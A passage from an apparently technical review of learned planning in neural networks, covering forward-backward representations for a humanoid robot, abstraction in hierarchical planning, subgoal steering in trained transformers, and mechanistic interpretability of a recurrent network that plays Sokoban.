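Forward-backward representations avoid this search through policies by using the goal itself to select one. The network computes two lists of numbers. The forward list *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) summarises where the agent will go, and the backward list *B*(*s*⁺) summarises a state it might visit. Their product approximates the successor measure, relative to how often each state appears in the data:

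*M*ᶻ(*s*, *a*, *s*⁺) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *B*(*s*⁺) ρ(*s*⁺),

where ρ is the share of the data in that state. The task vector *z* specifies the goal. It is the average of reward times backward list over the states in the data,

*z* = E[*r*(*s*) *B*(*s*)].

Putting these into the formula for *Q* leaves just

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*) · *z*,

and the policy takes the action for which this number is largest.

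If *z* had 25 entries, it could list the reward for each square on the map, up to a constant factor. In practice, *B* compresses the states into fewer numbers, and two rewards that lead to the same *z* produce the same behaviour.

The definition is circular, because *F* predicts the future under a policy that depends on *F*. Training resolves this gradually by drawing task vectors at random and adjusting *F* and *B* until the predictions from one state agree with those from the next. It uses no reward from later tasks. Touati and Ollivier proved in 2021 that if the fit were perfect for every *z*, the resulting policy would be optimal for any bounded reward.

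For example, a reward can favour E1 while penalising every visit to column C, which a marked square in a maze can't express. The method shows that weights can hold solutions for a very broad class of goals, but it doesn't show that a network would develop such a goal input by itself.

### One set of weights for a humanoid robot

The best-known practical test is *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which trained a forward-backward network in simulation to control the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints. The network also trained on 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long. Extra terms in the training objective rewarded movements that looked human and penalised ones that could damage the robot, so the policy doesn't just maximise whatever reward goes into *z*.

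The network accepts three kinds of goal. For a reward, *z* is the average described above, estimated from a sample of states. For a target pose, *z* is the backward list of that pose. To follow a movement, the network receives a sequence of task vectors, each computed from the next few frames.

With one set of weights and no further training, the real robot followed walking, dancing and fighting movements, settled into randomly chosen poses, and carried out commands such as crouching or moving at a given speed. Because the task vector *z* is an average of rewards times backward lists, adding two rewards adds their task vectors. Li and colleagues used this to make the robot walk backwards with its arms raised. In another test, the robot's goal was to stand with outstretched arms. When someone pulled it to the ground, it got up and returned to the pose, even though its task vector never changed.

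These demonstrations covered a few selected tasks, and Li and colleagues call this part of the evaluation qualitative. In simulation, they compared the network with an idealised version that had complete information about the robot's state and ran without random changes to the robot's physics. The deployable network was 2.5 per cent worse at following movements, 10.7 per cent worse at reaching poses and 25.9 per cent worse at earning rewards. It did very badly in some runs with a reward, possibly because a small sample of states gave a poor estimate of *z*.

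The task vector can also be adjusted after training. With an extra 4 kg attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg and hit something within five seconds. Li and colleagues then tested candidate vectors in simulation and found a *z* that kept it up for more than 15 seconds, without changing the weights. The network could already produce a suitable movement, but the standard formula for *z* didn't produce the vector for it. They note that the range and quality of the robot's behaviour still depend on the movements it saw in training.

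### Where stored occupancy fails

The successor measure depends on where the walls are as well as on the policy, so it becomes inaccurate when the environment changes. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, trained forward-backward networks on grids whose walls and doors moved between episodes. The network had no way to identify the current layout, so it averaged the futures from all of them. The resulting policy performed poorly in every layout, including those in the training data.

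To fix this, they added a transformer that reads a short record of recent moves and computes a description of the current layout, which becomes another input to *F*. This worked for layouts not in the training data, and returns were up to twice those of other methods. The transformer moves some of the information about the environment from the weights into the activations, where it can differ between episodes.

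Gaps in the training data cause a different problem. In one experiment in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), the agent learned from data without any moves to the left, then had to reach two targets. The standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither target after a million learning steps. A version that lowers the estimates for unfamiliar actions reached both. Jeen also found that noisy observations can make the network misidentify its task if they affect *B*, or its current state if they affect *F*.

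Some goals don't fit the format. A reward that depends only on the current state can't express "visit every square in column B", because the value of entering B3 depends on whether the agent has been there before. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case with one state and two actions, where the goal is to use both actions equally often. No fixed rewards for the two actions make an even mixture better than every other policy, and the standard method may produce only policies that always choose the same action.

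Their version trains policies that act partly at random, and at run time it searches over task vectors for one that does well on the new goal. They prove that, if the fit is perfect, some task vector comes arbitrarily close to the best result for any goal that is a smooth function of how much time the agent spends in each state. This widens the range of goals but requires a search, which compares stored policies and doesn't look ahead through individual moves.

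Di Ventura and colleagues compared several of these methods in a grid of 104 squares, small enough to calculate every error exactly. The methods had similar total errors, but from different sources. Some lost accuracy by compressing the reward, others by searching through too few policies or by approximating *M* badly.

### What each form can combine

| | Stored routes | Stored geometry | Stored future occupancy |
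|---|---|---|---|
| What the weights hold | Edges and observed reachability, up to two entries for each pair of nodes | A position for each node | A compressed successor measure for a family of policies |
| Work at run time | Add two scores for each possible next node | Compare the goal's position with that of each possible next node | Compute *z* once for each goal, then one value for each action |
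| Combinations absent from training | Joins an edge to a recorded reachability, but mostly fails on longer chains | Links nodes up to ten steps apart on path-star graphs, but only approximately | Handles new rewards and sums of rewards, but not goals that depend on the agent's history |

The order of the columns roughly matches how far each form generalizes beyond its training examples, but the evidence differs in kind. Ordinary next-node training produced the stored routes and the geometry without anyone designing them, though only on artificial graphs. Stored occupancy works on a physical robot, but researchers built the goal input and chose a training objective that gives that input its meaning.

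All three forms become outdated when the map changes. If the gap in the wall moves from row 5 to row 1, the stored edges, positions and occupancies still describe the old map. A network that gets a new map each time must therefore compute what is reachable in each forward pass.

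## Abstractions that shorten the search

A network that gets a new map each time must work out a route in a limited number of layers. It can do more with those layers if it first shrinks the problem with an abstraction, a description that keeps only the features that matter for planning.

State abstraction merges situations that differ only in irrelevant detail, so the search has fewer situations to consider. Temporal abstraction treats a run of actions as one step, so a plan contains fewer decisions.

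### Merging situations

If every square on the 25-square map has a lamp that can be on or off, a full description of the situation includes the 25 lamps as well as the agent's position. That makes 25 × 2²⁵, or about 839 million, possible situations. When every goal is a square to reach, the lamps make no difference, so a planner that ignores them has only 25 states to consider. It loses nothing by merging situations that differ only in their lamps, because they all allow the same moves to the same squares.

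Such perfect matches may be rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact abstraction cannot merge any situations when no two are exactly alike, and they study approximate abstraction instead. If each lit lamp delayed a passing agent by a hundredth of a second, an exact abstraction could no longer ignore the lamps. A planner that ignored them anyway would lose at most 0.12 seconds on a 12-move trip.

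### Treating several moves as one step

*Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the option, the standard form of temporal abstraction in reinforcement learning. An option is a policy together with rules for where it can start and when it stops. The paper's examples include picking up an object and going to lunch. On the map, "go to the gap" could be an option that starts anywhere on the left and stops at C5.

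An agent that never turns straight back has at most three moves to choose from at each step, so there are at most 3¹² = 531,441 possible 12-move plans. Three waypoints between A1 and E1 (A4, C5 and E4) split the route into four legs of three moves. Each leg has at most 3³ = 27 possible sequences, so the planner has to try at most 4 × 27 = 108.

The saving grows with the length of the plan. If the legs stay at three moves, a plan of *n* moves takes 9*n* sequences instead of 3ⁿ. For 24 moves, that is 216 instead of about 282 billion. *A Theory of Abstraction for Hierarchical Planning* shows that planning at several levels can reduce an exponential search to a linear one in this way, and describes an algorithm that finds a suitable abstraction for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It also warns that the necessary assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general. (On the small map, a search that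 remembers where it has been never needs more than 25 squares anyway. The arithmetic matters for problems with too many situations to record.)

One assumption is that the waypoints lie on a good route. If the planner picks C1 as the halfway point of a 12-move plan because C1 is only two columns from E1, it has six moves left for a trip that takes ten. It would then find no 12-move plan, even though one exists.

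The legs also have to be independent. Suppose stepping on A5 closes the gap for good. The agent can get from A4 to C5 in three moves through either A5 or B4, and a planner that solves each leg separately could choose either route. If it goes through A5, the next leg becomes impossible.

The arithmetic also leaves out the computation needed to find the waypoints. If the planner has five candidates for each of the three waypoints, it can try all 27 sequences from the start and from each of the 15 candidates, for a total of 432. That is still less than 0.1% of 531,441, but the planner needs a source of candidates.

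### When an abstraction hides the only solution

A locked door now blocks the gap, and the key is on A1. The agent starts on C5, has to reach E5, and picks up the key automatically when it steps on A1. It must fetch the key first, so the shortest route takes 14 moves: six to A1, six back to C5, and two through the door to E5.

A planner that merges situations with and without the key can't find this solution. If it assumes the door opens whenever it would open in at least one of the merged situations, it plans to move right twice, and the agent walks into a locked door. If it assumes the door opens only when it would open in all of them, E5 seems unreachable. Either way, fetching the key seems pointless because it changes nothing in the abstract description.

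Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, studied a condition that rules out such failures. An abstraction has this property if, whenever the full problem has a solution, the planner can fill in the details of any abstract plan without going back to choose a different one. In a later paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they call this a strong requirement that practical problems often fail to meet, and analyse how much search is needed depending on the probability that the details of a given abstract plan can be filled in.

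A rough calculation suggests that an abstraction can be wrong quite often and still be useful. If one abstract plan in ten works, and the planner tries 108 sequences for each plan, it tries 1,080 on average. It loses its advantage over trying all 531,441 sequences only when fewer than about one abstract plan in 4,900 works. The calculation assumes that at least one abstract plan works, which isn't true in the case of the locked door.

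It is safer to use the abstract plan only as a heuristic. If the planner makes the optimistic assumption about the door, the abstract plan's length of two moves never exceeds the true number of moves needed, as with the solution to a relaxed problem. A search over the full situations, including the key, can use that length as an estimate and still find the 14-move solution, although the estimate helps little.

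### Why one abstraction might serve many goals

An abstraction transfers to a new goal only if it keeps the details that matter to that goal. A planner can ignore the lamps for any goal that concerns only the agent's position, but it has to represent them for the goal "switch on the lamp on B3".

Wentworth claims that distant parts of the world interact through a few summary variables, which would explain why one abstraction could serve very different goals. For example, collisions between the many air molecules in a car tyre quickly scramble the details of their individual movements, and the car's handling depends on little more than the pressure. A driver can therefore plan a trip to any destination without knowing anything else about the air in the tyres.

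In symbols, let *X* be the detailed state of one part of the world, *Y* the state of a distant part, and *S*(*X*) a short summary of *X*. The claim is that, at least approximately,

P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y* | *S*(*X*)).

If a goal gives each outcome *Y* a score *u*(*Y*), then it follows that

E[*u*(*Y*) | *X*] = E[*u*(*Y*) | *S*(*X*)].

This holds for every scoring rule *u*, so a planner can use the same summary for any goal that concerns only *Y*.

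The wall on the map has a similar effect, so for goals on the right, a planner can merge the 15 squares on the left into seven groups by their distance from C5. This grouping fails for goals on the left. B5 and C4 are in the same group because both are one move from C5, but B5 is one move from A5 and C4 is three. The argument therefore supports sharing abstractions between distant goals, but nearby goals may need the details.

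Some details do still matter far from their source. A letter can carry thousands of characters across the world, and changing one digit of an account number can send money to the wrong person. People copy and check such information to keep noise from destroying it. No short summary of the letter would serve every goal of its reader, so the claim can hold only as a general tendency with exceptions. The claim would be doubtful if predictions about distant events usually kept improving as one added more detail about their causes. It would also count against the claim if trained networks with different distant goals in the same environment kept different summaries, or if a network had to learn new abstractions for each new distant goal.

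Abstractions can also transfer because tasks are alike. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman give a general algorithm for learning what information is irrelevant in one problem and applying that knowledge to another. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* introduces abstractions with guarantees for a whole distribution of tasks. These guarantees don't extend to new kinds of task. For example, the agent can safely ignore the lamps if no task in the distribution involves them, but not if it is later asked to switch one on.

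A planner in a varied world would probably have to keep making new abstractions. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* suggests that a network could define a new object in terms of familiar ones, then discard the object's internal structure and keep only the properties that matter from outside. For example, a network playing a platform game could treat poisoned spikes as a single obstacle with its own rules. If the network does this imperfectly, the abstraction may be "leaky" and keep traces of the parts it came from. The essay is an account of how planning might develop, which its author labels highly speculative, and it includes no experiments.

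### Subgoals in networks that predict actions

Researchers can build temporal abstraction into a network. In *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, the lower level of a world model updates part of its state only rarely, and the upper level predicts only the situations in which that part changes. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf et al., 2025) instead looks for temporal abstractions in networks trained only to predict what happens next.

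The network was trained on recordings of expert agents that had to step on coloured squares in a particular order. Stepping on the wrong colour ended the attempt. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or descriptions of the task, so the network had to infer each agent's goal from its behaviour. The positions of the coloured squares, the walls and the agent changed with every attempt.

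| | Grid world | Simulated four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 7 × 7 squares, four of them walls | 4 × 4 squares, one of them a wall |
| Colours | Eight | Four |
| Actions | Four moves | Forces on eight joints |
| Time limit | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| Subgoals | Four fixed pairs of colours | Four single colours |
| Training tasks | Three pairs in a row | Three colours in a row |
| Test task | Six pairs in a row | Four colours in a row |
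| Network | Six-layer transformer | Eight-layer recurrent network |

The test tasks are longer than the training tasks and put the subgoals in a new order. The grid world has 12 possible transitions from one pair of colours to a different pair. The 16 training tasks include eight of these transitions, and the test task uses only the other four. The robot's test task also uses only transitions absent from training.

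Kobayashi and colleagues first trained linear probes to read the agent's current subgoal from the grid-world network's activations. Accuracy was about 30 per cent in the early layers and rose to about 50 per cent around the middle, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Perfect accuracy is impossible because an agent heading for red may start with the same moves as one heading for green. The probes assigned higher probability to the correct subgoal as the network processed more of the agent's moves.

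To test whether they could make the network pursue a chosen subgoal, the researchers froze its weights and added a linear controller between two layers. If *e* is the list of activations at that point, the controller changes it to

*e* + *Ue*,

where *U* is a matrix. Steering with a fixed direction makes the same change every time, but here the change depends on the current activations. The researchers trained one matrix for each subgoal on recordings with the subgoals labelled. They then switched the matrices on in the order that the test task required, and the networks completed the new tasks with a high success rate.

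The controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers translate a subgoal into individual moves, so an edit near the output comes too late.

This goes further than moving the marked target in the maze network, because all the coloured squares stay in view and the controller selects which one the agent heads for. Each matrix was trained on labelled examples, so it may supply part of the ability itself. But one matrix per subgoal worked even when the walls and colours were in new places, so it must have relied heavily on what the network already computed.

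### Learning when to switch

In a further experiment, a second network, which Kobayashi and colleagues call a metacontroller, had to find the subgoals without labels. It reads the first network's activations and proposes a code of eight numbers, which a decoder turns into a matrix *U*. A gate β between 0 and 1 determines whether the new code replaces the old one:

*z*ₜ = β*z̃*ₜ + (1 − β)*z*ₜ₋₁,

where *z̃*ₜ is the proposed code and *z*ₜ₋₁ is the code from the previous step. For example, if one number in the old code is 2 and the proposal is −1, a gate of 0.02 gives 1.94, which almost keeps the old value. A gate of 0.98 gives −0.94, which almost replaces it.

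The metacontroller was trained to help the frozen network predict the experts' actions, with a penalty on the amount of information in its codes. During training it received the whole recording, including later steps, because an agent's goal often becomes clear only later. The gate used only past information. Although the training objective did not directly require the gate to switch rarely, it ended up almost fully closed most of the time and opened when the agent changed subgoals.

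Reusing the codes in new situations worked less well. In one test, the researchers took the code for a colour from one layout and applied it partway through the robot's run in another. The robot reached that colour 36 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent without the code. For a transition absent from training, the success rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes came from noisy samples, which may partly explain the modest gains.

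The metacontroller needed a network that had already learned to predict actions. When the two trained together, the gate in most cases opened only once, at the very start. This is good evidence that ordinary prediction had already organised the activations in a way that suited the subgoals.

### Reinforcement learning over subgoals

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the test tasks, giving a single reward at the end only if the agent had visited every colour in the right order. The usual approach lets the network try individual actions and reinforces the successful attempts. With this approach, the trained network had almost nothing to learn from, because it succeeded by chance only about once in a million attempts.

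Kobayashi and colleagues train a new policy to choose codes instead of actions, which they call internal reinforcement learning. The original network, the decoder and the gate stay fixed, and the policy chooses again only when the gate opens. The grid-world test task then takes about six decisions, one for each pair of colours in the sequence. If the policy chose among the four pairs at random and the network carried out every choice perfectly, the policy would find the right order about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts. The codes shorten the search as waypoints do, with subgoals supplied by earlier training.

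Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments. For the robot, Kobayashi and colleagues measured success relative to the expert, which completed the test task only 70 per cent of the time. All the alternatives failed to learn within a million attempts:

- reinforcement learning on individual actions;
- CompILE, an earlier method for finding subgoals in unlabelled recordings;
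- a metacontroller trained together with the original network;
- a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step.

The last of these succeeded occasionally at first but didn't improve. Because it switched codes at every step, it had many more decisions to credit or blame for a single reward. Kobayashi and colleagues also argue mathematically that the noise in the learning signal grows with the number of steps when learning works on individual actions, but not when one code covers the whole run.

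### Who chooses the subgoals

No experiment showed the original network choosing its own subgoals. In the experiment with labels, the researchers supplied the order, and in the later ones an added network determined it. On its own, the original network mostly reproduced the kinds of sequences in its training data. The probes read an estimate of another agent's subgoal from the original network's activations, and such an estimate is useful for prediction whether or not the network plans anything.

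The controllers show that a user could give the network a new sequence of familiar subgoals without changing its weights. Internal reinforcement learning is weaker evidence for a goal-agnostic planner, because the policy had to learn the required order from rewards and would need retraining for a different order. Neither experiment tested a new kind of subgoal, such as avoiding a colour for as long as possible. The experiments also don't show how the network finds its way to a colour, and with so few walls, simple rules for getting around them might be enough.

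Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their environments were simple and controlled, and they leave larger models to future work. Language models show some hints of a similar structure. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) argues that the best steering direction changes between phases of reasoning, so adding the same direction throughout controls a model poorly. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs Through Reinforcement Learning* describes models that first improve at carrying out individual procedures and only later at high-level strategy. Both findings fit a model that works through a series of subgoals, but a model could also need different steering in different phases without representing any subgoal in advance.

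## Search in a recurrent network: the Sokoban case

Kobayashi and colleagues could make their network head for a chosen colour, but they didn't work out how it found the way there. Researchers have traced much of this process down to individual weights in a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if there is room. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in this research have 8 × 8 squares inside the outer walls, with four boxes and four targets. A program generates the layouts, so researchers can test a network on levels it has never seen.

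### Training without a search program

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, a stack of recurrent convolutional layers called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the level. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move.

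Unlike other networks of the time, the DRC has no planning algorithm, such as tree search or dynamic programming, built into its structure. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 57 per cent for a network built around a search tree and 56 per cent for one built around dynamic programming. However, a large network without recurrence or any planning structure solved 96 per cent, so a high score by itself is weak evidence of planning.

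Stronger evidence comes from giving the trained network extra computation. Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network could run its layers again on the same picture. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose by about 5 per cent. A network that only maps each picture to a move would not improve, because the picture stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six extra steps raised its solve rate by 4.7 per cent. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps.

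### Reading plans with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the activations of another DRC(3,3) network. One linear probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if at all. A second predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. The probes read only the activations at that square and did far better than probes trained on the raw board.

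The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first followed a route that looked shorter but was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues also made the player wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra runs of its layers. Over the wait, the arrows came to match the player's later moves better.

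To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for turning onto the long route to the activations at its first square. With this edit in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of levels, compared with 27.8 per cent for random edits of similar size. For edits to a box's route, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. After the edit, the probes usually showed a new plan along the long route, which suggests that the edit changed the plan and not just the next move.

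Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans could be read more clearly from their activations gained more from five extra steps of computation at the start of a level. This would be expected if extra computation helps by improving the plan, but both measures could have risen because the network was getting better at the game. In the 2024 network, most of the benefit from extra computation appeared within the first 70 million training steps.

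### Why extra time helps

DRC(3,3) tends to need extra time to solve levels where an early push does lasting damage. Taufeeque and colleagues found that without the extra time, the network put the first box on a target about four steps too early in these levels, which could block the way for the other boxes. With six extra steps, it avoided this mistake.

The player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, although every step lowers the score by 0.1 points. These circles mostly give the network extra time to compute, though a few may be accidental. The probes' predictions were less accurate at the start of a circle than at comparable moments elsewhere, and they improved faster during it. Making the player wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced circles with the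 same number of steps standing still, the player then made the same moves as before for 30 steps or more in at least 60 per cent of levels.

### A plan made of channels

A probe combines many channels into a single reading. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025; published at ICLR 2026) showed that the plan can also be read directly from individual channels.

Take an open part of a level, with a box on A1 and a target on C3. The box can reach the target by either of two routes, drawn here as the direction of the push from each square:

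```
Down, then right        Right, then down

     A  B  C                 A  B  C
1    ↓  .  .            1    →  →  ↓
2    ↓  .  .            2    .  .  ↓
3    →  →  ×            3    .  .  ×
```

If the network plans the route on the left, its "down" channels have high values on A1 and A2, and its "right" channels have high values on A3 and B3. The next push is in whichever direction is active on the box's current square. This resembles the single-goal policy of arrows on the 25-square map, except that the network computes new arrows for each level.

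The network has 96 channels. Twenty hold future box pushes, ten hold the player's future steps, and 29 hold a mixture of directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mark objects such as targets, eight hold the player's next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

When two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, the network stores the later push in a long-term channel, which covers roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Once the first box has gone through, the later push moves to a short-term channel, where the network can use it.

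To test this interpretation of the channels, the researchers repeatedly erased the values that selected channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute those values from the picture and the remaining channels, but it couldn't use the selected channels as memory.

| Channels erased | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6 per cent |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5 per cent |
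| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3 per cent |

The last row shows that the difference in number does not fully explain why erasing 59 channels does more damage than erasing 37. The 10.5 per cent drop shows that the other channels also carry useful information from one step to the next.

In another test, the researchers rewrote channels to make the player take a different action. Over 10,000 moves, rewriting the box and player channels together succeeded in 88.1 per cent of cases. Rewriting only the box channels succeeded in 86.3 per cent and only the player channels in 53.2 per cent, compared with 82.5 and 20.7 per cent for the 2024 probes. The player channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. That may also explain why Bush and colleagues had so much success with the player's route, since in their levels the player first had to walk to the boxes.

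### How routes grow

Because the researchers knew what individual channels represent, they could read part of the planning algorithm from the weights connecting those channels. In a convolutional layer, these weights form kernels, small grids of weights used to compute a square's new value from the old values on and around it.

One set of kernels responds to the picture. It raises the path channels on squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player, which gives every route a beginning and an end. A second set, the plan extension kernels, lengthens these pieces. Write *R* for a channel that holds pushes to the right and *D* for one that holds pushes down. Leaving out the layer's other arithmetic, the new value for a push to the right from B2 is

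*R*(B2) = *a* · *R*(A2) + *b* · *R*(C2) + *c* · *D*(B1) + other terms.

The first term extends a route forwards. A box pushed right from A2 lands on B2, where the player can keep pushing it. The second extends a route backwards from its target. If the plan is to push the box right from C2, the box must first reach C2, and a push right from B2 would bring it there. The third term adds a turn, because a box pushed down from B1 also lands on B2. The weights for turning are smaller than those for going straight, so routes tend to turn only when necessary.

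The network applies the same weights at every square, so it doesn't need a stored route for any particular level. Growing a route from both ends at once also suits a network with limited depth. If each layer extends a route by one square, a route of 12 pushes takes 12 layers to build from one end but only six from both.

On their own, the kernels would extend routes through walls and past targets. Other weights prevent this by adding negative values to the path channels at walls, at targets and next to boxes.

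The boxes' routes determine where the player has to go. The network copies each push into the player channels, shifted by one square because the player stands behind the box. Similar extension kernels then search for a path from the player to the box. Finally, a few channels pick out the direction on the player's square and spread it over the whole grid, where the output layers read it. Rewriting those last channels changed the player's move in 99.7 per cent of cases.

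### Choosing between two equal routes

In the example with the box on A1, both routes take four pushes. The picture kernels activate "down" and "right" on A1, and near the target they activate "right" on B3 and "down" on C2. One round of extension completes both routes by adding A2 and B1 from the box's side, and A3 and C1 from the target's side.

They conflict on only one square, A1, where the player can push the box down or right but not both. There, the short-term channel for each direction strengthens itself and inhibits the others by subtracting from them. Suppose, for illustration, that each round multiplies a channel's value by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other channel's value.

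| Round | "Down" on A1 | "Right" on A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.14 | −0.14 |

A small initial lead is therefore enough to settle the choice. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a level with one box and two equally good routes. Both routes were visible during the network's first step, and the network had settled the choice at the box by the end of the second. A slight bias in the weights breaks ties, since "down" strengthens itself more than "right" does. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

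Long-term channels don't take part in this competition, so they can store a later push in a different direction. The pattern of inhibition formed between about 10 and 19 million steps into a training run of two billion.

### Backing out of a dead end

The network has to remove a route that runs into a wall, or that route will keep competing with better ones. The extension kernels also remove these routes, because they spread negative values along a route just as they spread positive ones.

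In one 20 × 20 level, the route growing backwards from the target reached a fork. It went straight, as the larger weights for straight routes would suggest, then turned at a wall and ran into another. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the branch and weakened it at the fork, which let the other branch grow until it met the route from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through it.

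A repeat of the test used cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive stopped the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. The short-term channels are a less clean test of backtracking because competition between directions also produces negative values in them.

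### Longer routes and other networks

The 2024 paper had already found that the recurrent part of the network can work on boards larger than the 10 × 10 grids it was trained on. The original output layers accept only one board size, so the researchers replaced them with small probes that read the next move. The network then solved 64 of 484 published levels that were larger in both dimensions. But it failed on a simple zigzag corridor on boards 16 × 16 or larger, no matter how much extra time it had.

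This happens because a route in the path channels loses strength as it grows, and training on small boards never required very long routes. If each square kept 90 per cent of the previous square's activation, only about 4 per cent of the original activation would remain after 30 squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network plan further without retraining it. They multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the activations, including the extension kernels, by a constant. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 × 25 and a 40 × 40 level it had failed to solve before. (The main text gives 1.4 for the 40 × 40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The result is good evidence that the researchers understood why the network had failed. It is weaker evidence about the extension kernels specifically, because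 scaling only the path channels' kernels didn't work as well.

Four other DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kind of path channels and extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed the same pattern of inhibition. The account still doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route for no apparent reason.

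### Whether the network searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) doesn't do this, because they found no representation of each plan's value and the benefit of extra time didn't depend on how many states A* had to expand to solve a level.

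The later results weaken both reasons. A* expands one state at a time, but a network that extends many routes at once doesn't necessarily take longer when A* has more states to expand. The strength of the path channels also works partly like a value function, although it is spread over the squares of a route instead of being a single number for the whole plan. Targets supply positive values and obstacles supply negative ones, these values spread along the routes, and the network selects the strongest direction.

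This value differs from the reward in training. Each step subtracts 0.1 points from the reward, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the strength of the channels doesn't account for length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by writing two unfinished routes into the activations, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and took the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network took the shorter one. It normally takes short routes only because these tend to connect first.

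The kernels also encode part of a transition model. Their weights encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values at walls rule out impossible moves. The network learned this model while learning to play, although training rewarded only the player's success.

The network's planning also involves a form of abstraction, since it looks for routes for the boxes and uses them to work out the player's steps. It can therefore form a plan for a box before it has found a way for the player to reach that box.

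These findings are strong evidence of learned search. The competition between routes seems to meet even Oliver Sourbut's narrower definition, which requires a process to propose options and then evaluate them. The researchers also present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. That claim depends on whether the strengths of the path channels count as an explicitly represented objective. These strengths rank routes, but the preference for short routes is implicit in how the routes grow.

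### One kind of goal

The evidence for goal-agnostic planning is much weaker, because every level has the same kind of goal, which is to get every box onto a target. The target positions do change from level to level, and the network gets them from the picture. There are 635,376 ways to place four targets on an empty 8 × 8 board, so the planner has to handle many goals of this one kind.

Some of the machinery could in principle serve other goals. The extension kernels and the signals from walls encode how boxes move, which would be just as useful for pushing a box into a chosen corner. But the kernels that start and stop routes respond specifically to targets. If each box had its own target, these kernels would have to distinguish between targets, which training did not require. The network's input also has no obvious way to represent a goal such as "leave the box on A1 where it is".

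The interventions don't fill this gap. Rewriting a path channel gives the network a different move or route, usually towards the same targets. In the maze network, by contrast, editing the cheese channels could move the target.

An earlier experiment from the same line of research gives an example of real search with a narrow range of goals. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent network that learned to draw the path between two points in 9 × 9 mazes and was then run on a 33 × 33 maze. Its output at each step suggests that it marks the two endpoints as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spreads these values through the corridors until only the path remains. Because this method can connect any two points in such a maze, the post calls the network a learned optimizer, though one with a "very limited" range of goals.

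Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man and in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban. But they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The structure of the Sokoban board makes a route easier for the DRC to represent, because every channel has one value per square and a push moves a box only to the next square. A network whose activations don't match its environment in this way would need another way to represent a route.

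## Search within a fixed number of layers

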